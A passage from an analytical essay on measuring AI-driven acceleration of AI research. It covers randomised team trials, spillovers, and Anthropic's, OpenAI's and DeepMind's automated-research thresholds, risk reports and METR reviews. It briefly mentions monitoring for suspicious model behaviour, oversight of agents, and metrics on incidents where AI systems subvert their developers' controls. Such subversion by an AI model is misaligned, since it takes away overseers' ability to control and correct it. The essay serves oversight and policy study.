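A spread of 0.5 means about two thirds of teams progress at 0.6 to 1.65 times the typical rate. With that spread, the trial needs 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.164, or about 24 teams in each group, to detect a 1.5x effect. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of teams needed, because s is squared.

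| True effect of AI | Teams per group, spread 0.5 | Teams per group, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 119 | 473 |
| 1.5x | 24 | 96 |
| 2x | 9 | 33 |

Forty-eight teams of five would require 240 researchers, a large part of any company's research staff. The spread may also be larger than 0.5. If a few large discoveries account for much of algorithmic progress, most teams will find little in a given quarter and one or two will find a lot. A team that finds nothing has a rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the developer would have to run the trial until nearly every team has found something, or use another method of analysis.

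Measuring each team's rate of progress before the trial and adjusting for it cuts the number of teams needed from 24 per group to 13, if the earlier and later rates have a correlation of 0.7. With the same correlation, the trial would need only about eight teams in total if every team worked for one period with AI and one without, in random order. But what a team learns or builds with AI in the first period carries over into the second.

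Counting more tasks per team helps only to a limited extent, because a team's tasks share the same people and problem. If the correlation between tasks in the same team is 0.2, then 20 tasks carry about as much information as four independent ones. METR could detect a 19% effect with only 16 programmers because it assigned tasks, not programmers, to the two conditions, so each programmer worked under both.

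### Spillovers through shared code and chips

The formula is valid only if giving AI to one team has no effect on the others, which is rarely true within one company. Teams share a codebase and chips and discuss their results, so one team's use of AI can help or hurt a team without it.

In the next table, half of a company's teams get AI, and each pace is relative to a company where nobody has it:

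| Situation | Teams with AI | Teams without | Effect the trial measures | Average pace of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5x | 1.25 |
| Other teams use the AI teams' code and ideas | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.25x | 1.35 |
| AI teams crowd others off the chips | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5x | 1.0 |

When teams share code and ideas, the trial measures a smaller effect even though the company gains more. Competition for chips is more misleading. The trial measures 1.5x, but the company as a whole moves no faster than before, because every experiment the AI teams add displaces one that another team would have run.

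A fixed quota of chips for each team prevents the crowding. Shared code and ideas are harder to control, because forbidding researchers to talk to each other would damage the research that the trial is supposed to measure. The developer can instead randomise whole departments that share little with each other, but a company may have only six or eight such departments, far fewer than the 48 teams in the example.

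Another option is to vary how many teams in each department get AI, for instance a quarter in some departments and three quarters in others. If teams without AI do better in departments where more teams have it, the difference is an estimate of the spillover. This also needs many departments, so it may be practical only for a quick measure such as completed experiments.

### From a faster task to a faster company

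A speedup on single tasks leads to a smaller speedup in the company's overall rate of progress. Suppose that 40% of research hours go to work like the task in METR's pilot, and that the newer model makes this work 1.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up anything else. Research labour as a whole then becomes about 1.2 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute, algorithmic progress becomes only about 1.1 times as fast.

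Researchers may also use AI mainly for a few kinds of work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million work-related messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. AI companies use agents far more heavily, so their researchers may get help with more of the research process.

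Even if AI speeds up whole teams, the company may gain less than each team does, because teams that use the same model may get the same suggestions, as most of the models in Prime Intellect's speedrun trials did. If ten teams each find improvements 1.5 times as fast but half of the extra improvements are duplicates, the company finds distinct improvements only 1.25 times as fast. The savings from these improvements may also overlap when the company combines them in one training recipe.

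A trial that gives AI to a few teams in an otherwise unchanged company can also miss larger gains, because it can't show what the company would achieve by reorganising around AI. Once all its staff have AI, the company could, for example, start projects that would have needed too many people before or move reviewers to where they are most needed.

### The share of the credit that a trial can settle

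Trials are best suited to measuring labour uplift, the growth-accounting figure for which surveys and code counts are the weakest evidence. A good estimate would test METR's judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the total pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old pace. Greenblatt's figures imply that, with experiment compute on its old trend, AI would have to make researchers about 4.2 times as productive to add that much, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. An uplift of 2x would add only about 0.3 of the old pace. If a trial clearly found 2x, either AI's direct effect is much smaller than METR believes or the formula undervalues labour.

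Parallel teams with fixed compute would also help test the formula. If AI makes researchers three times as productive but their teams progress only 1.8 times as fast, the implied labour exponent is about 0.53. Giving half the teams in each group twice as many chips would show whether AI helps more when compute is plentiful. If it does, labour and compute are complements.

Such a trial would resolve only part of the dispute with Tadepalli. It could show how much faster research goes with AI, with more chips, and with both, but not how many chips Anthropic bought because of AI. It also couldn't measure how much of the acceleration came from expanding reinforcement learning, since every team would benefit from that equally.

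A trial could still provide evidence about the past. If AI assistance started Anthropic's acceleration in October 2025, the tools responsible would have been in use by about May of that year, when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic could randomly assign some researchers to Opus 4 and others to no AI for a few weeks. People have since become better at working with agents and probably worse at working without them, which would make Opus 4 look more useful than it was in 2025. If the trial still found only a small gain, AI assistance probably did not start the acceleration.

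## How measured rates feed into company thresholds and public reports

Anthropic's safety policy depends partly on a rate of progress, so an estimate of how fast its models improve can change what the company is expected to do. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated research.

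Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

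### How much faster is twice as fast?

The policy gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic notes that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

Comparing progress with the rate expected without AI makes the policy's doubling harder to reach than comparing it with the old pace. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI has made it only 1.67 times as fast. METR's "about twice as fast" therefore falls short of the doubling if the policy's wording is read strictly. If other causes always supply a fifth of the acceleration, Anthropic has to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to meet the requirement.

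The comparison with past progress depends on which period Anthropic chooses. METR measured recent growth of about 29 points a year on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. If the fastest earlier pace was 15 points a year, the threshold is 30 and Anthropic has nearly reached it. If it was 18, which METR considers possible, the threshold is 36. The policy doesn't name an index, so Anthropic could use a different measure.

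The policy also doesn't say how long a doubling must last, although the baseline has to cover three generations. A single large jump, like the one with Claude Mythos Preview in April, could satisfy the numerical part of the test even if the next few models improved at the old pace. The requirement that the trend should lead to further acceleration gives some protection against this, but whether a trend meets it is a judgement about the future.

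Anthropic has revised the definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of progress. In July, it decided that AI would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose discoveries have become harder and the pace would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not met.

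Anthropic's reason is that the opposing forces could continue to cancel out, which would prevent runaway progress. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but a company can come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

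OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher threshold. Its "critical" level for self-improvement includes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. By Greenblatt's figures, a fivefold overall speed-up with compute on its old trend would require algorithms to improve 7 times as fast and researchers to be about 34 times as productive. A superhuman research agent would also meet the critical level. A model reaches the lower level, "high", if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

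Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a level for models that have already been used to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it doesn't specify how much faster. Companies revise these documents, so the table gives the version of each.

| Framework | Speed-up required | Baseline | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2x | Rate expected without AI, and fastest rate sustained without it over three model generations | Overall capabilities, no index named | Not stated |
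| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5x | 2024 | Calendar time for a generational improvement | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantial", no figure | Historical rates, no period named | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's baseline is the clearest because it refers to a past year, 2024, and so is fixed. But how much improvement counts as a generation is open to interpretation, so a company could appear to produce generations faster by releasing smaller improvements more often.

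### What crossing the threshold changes

Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop development. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the best-resourced states, but says it can't commit to taking these measures on its own.

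Anthropic may delay development in narrower circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research, so a measured rate of progress could affect whether development continues.

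The same label affects who checks the company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions, an outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version.

### The February report

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The report cited a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, its framing and its overly coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can noticeably change the result when only a few people are surveyed.

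METR's more important objection was to the argument itself, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Survey respondents may all doubt that a model can replace a researcher, even if the company's research has already sped up considerably. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would show a change earlier.

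METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by the time METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April.

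### Less than a factor of two

The second report came much closer to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covered the company's models up to 15 July, including an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared more powerful than the best Mythos model, and Anthropic didn't plan to release it. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

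With those tests exhausted, more depended on the measured pace of progress. In the public version, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

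METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that research had sped up 1.97-fold. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because no measure of a company's research pace is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and no bias, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to a level that most people would describe as "less than two" without qualification.

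METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not. So the two organisations disagreed more about how to describe an estimate so close to the threshold than about the facts.

The policy would be easier to apply if it said how much certainty a finding requires. METR's later estimate of the slope ratio was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If future intervals have the same proportions, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

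| Rule for declaring a doubling | Measured ratio needed |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | 1.4 |
| The best estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 |
| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | 2.5 |

A threshold meant as an early warning should probably use a rule close to the first, since waiting for near certainty takes many months. This would produce more false alarms, which seems acceptable when crossing the threshold mainly leads to better record-keeping and outside review. A company might reasonably want stronger evidence before it delays a model.

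The August report also affects the baseline. Zinner writes that Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced its 2025 speed-up, though it credited its models with helping to sustain the faster pace. If Anthropic had sustained part of that speed-up for three generations without significant help from AI, the pace it sustained would become the new baseline. A baseline of 22 points a year, for example, would raise the threshold to 44. The policy doesn't say how much help is significant, so readers can't tell when the last period without significant help ends.

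### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors, its filing for a stock market listing. Zinner traces the change through three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

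In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. This is compatible with the other statement, which is about the company's future pace, because the system card's assessment covers only a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

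Basing the decision on expectations makes sense because outcome measures come late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, when they will arrive or how much faster it expects to move. It also redacted material from METR's assessment, including its own forecasts for future models.

Publishing a forecast would let people check it later. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, AECI would rise by 7.5 points in six months, and at double that pace it would rise by 15. The 7.5-point difference is five times the scatter assumed in the earlier calculations, so results from two or three models near the end of the period would be enough to tell fairly clearly whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic would have to fix the benchmarks and the fitting method in advance. If it considers the forecast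 too sensitive to publish, it could give it to an auditor and release it six months later.

The November decision also exposes a gap in the policy. External review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, but according to the filing, the company has met the threshold through its expected pace, while its newest released model has not. If the policy is read literally, the company can be over the threshold without any model triggering a compulsory review. This matters soon because the next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic has said that it aims to have its reports reviewed anyway, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can demand a review.

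In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, 杨 (2026) says that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control. The company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible, according to the report.

### What companies could report

Thresholds like these would be easier to check if companies regularly published a measure of research progress. The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose include the yearly gain in compute efficiency, which is the growth of the compute multiplier.

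Chan and colleagues concede that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and recommend using several together. A gain in compute efficiency depends on the task and scale, so a company would also have to report its method and use the same one every year.

Chan and colleagues want companies and governments to prioritise several neglected metrics, but compute efficiency isn't among them. The company metrics include staff surveys, headcount, how researchers spend their time and how compute is divided. They suggest that governments collect confidential data on compute, spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls. These metrics would help explain why progress had sped up, or show whether people still controlled it, but only if someone had also measured the progress.

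In September, Anthropic published measurements of AI's share of research, oversight of agents and allocation of compute. None of the three is an outcome measure, so they could all be accurate without showing whether Anthropic has met its own threshold.

The compute figures would still help explain a measured speed-up, and the oversight figures matter because the same pace of progress is more dangerous when nobody can follow what the agents are doing.

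### Would a published rate help competitors?

Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the AI companies, which the US government has encouraged to police themselves. They also report that in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check whether the others had done so. A common measure of progress would let them do this, just as it lets a company check whether it has reached a threshold.

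Developers object that such details would help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The objection is strong for descriptions of methods and has some force for detailed rates. If a company revealed that its pretraining had improved 1.5-fold in a year and its reinforcement learning 8-fold, competitors would know to look for improvements in reinforcement learning. Quarterly figures could also reveal when the company made a major discovery, which might let competitors guess which project or researcher was responsible.

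Competitors learn much less if the company publishes only a single yearly ratio of its current rate to its own past rate. Suppose Anthropic reported that its compute multipliers were growing twice as fast, on a log scale, as in 2024. A competitor that thought the old rate was between 3x and 10x a year could conclude only that the new one was between 9x and 100x. It would also learn that faster progress was possible, which might encourage it to invest more, but it can already learn that from METR's published estimate.

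Anthropic already publishes ratios of this kind. It has said its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and in April it published its slope ratios for Mythos Preview. Since it can disclose those figures, it needs a more specific reason to withhold the growth of its compute multipliers relative to 2024.

However, a ratio alone is hard to check. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Anthropic's highest slope ratio for Mythos Preview with scores read off the company's chart. The chart seemed to show a rise of about 8 points in two months, or roughly six months of progress at the old pace, but the ratio of 4.28 implied more than eight months. The post suggests the scores may have been misread. Readers could have settled the question quickly if they had the underlying scores and the formula.

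Companies also have reasons to skew the ratio they report. A company about to sell shares may want its progress to look fast, while one close to a safety threshold may want it to look slow. The choice of baseline year or benchmarks could create either impression without any false data. An unaudited ratio would therefore be only a modest improvement on the statements companies make now.

Pooling figures across the industry would protect individual companies better, but it could hide the event that the thresholds are meant to detect. If one of five developers doubles its pace and the other four don't change, the average rises to only 1.2x. With only two companies in the pool, each could subtract its own figure from the total to work out the other's. Publishing the highest ratio without naming the company would be more useful than publishing an average, although observers could often guess which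 company it was.

Confidential access lets an auditor see the methods and raw results without revealing them to competitors. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to say whether its redactions are reasonable and whether they conceal anything material to a disagreement. METR needed access to the private report to calculate the 1.97 and to tell readers that the public wording understated the evidence. But Brinsa notes that METR thought its redacted assessment left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

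The best compromise is probably to publish the yearly ratio, the formula and the uncertainty, and let auditors check the calculation against the training records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If each organisation estimated the speed-up and AI's share of it before seeing the others' answers, readers could at least see how much the estimates depended on who made them.
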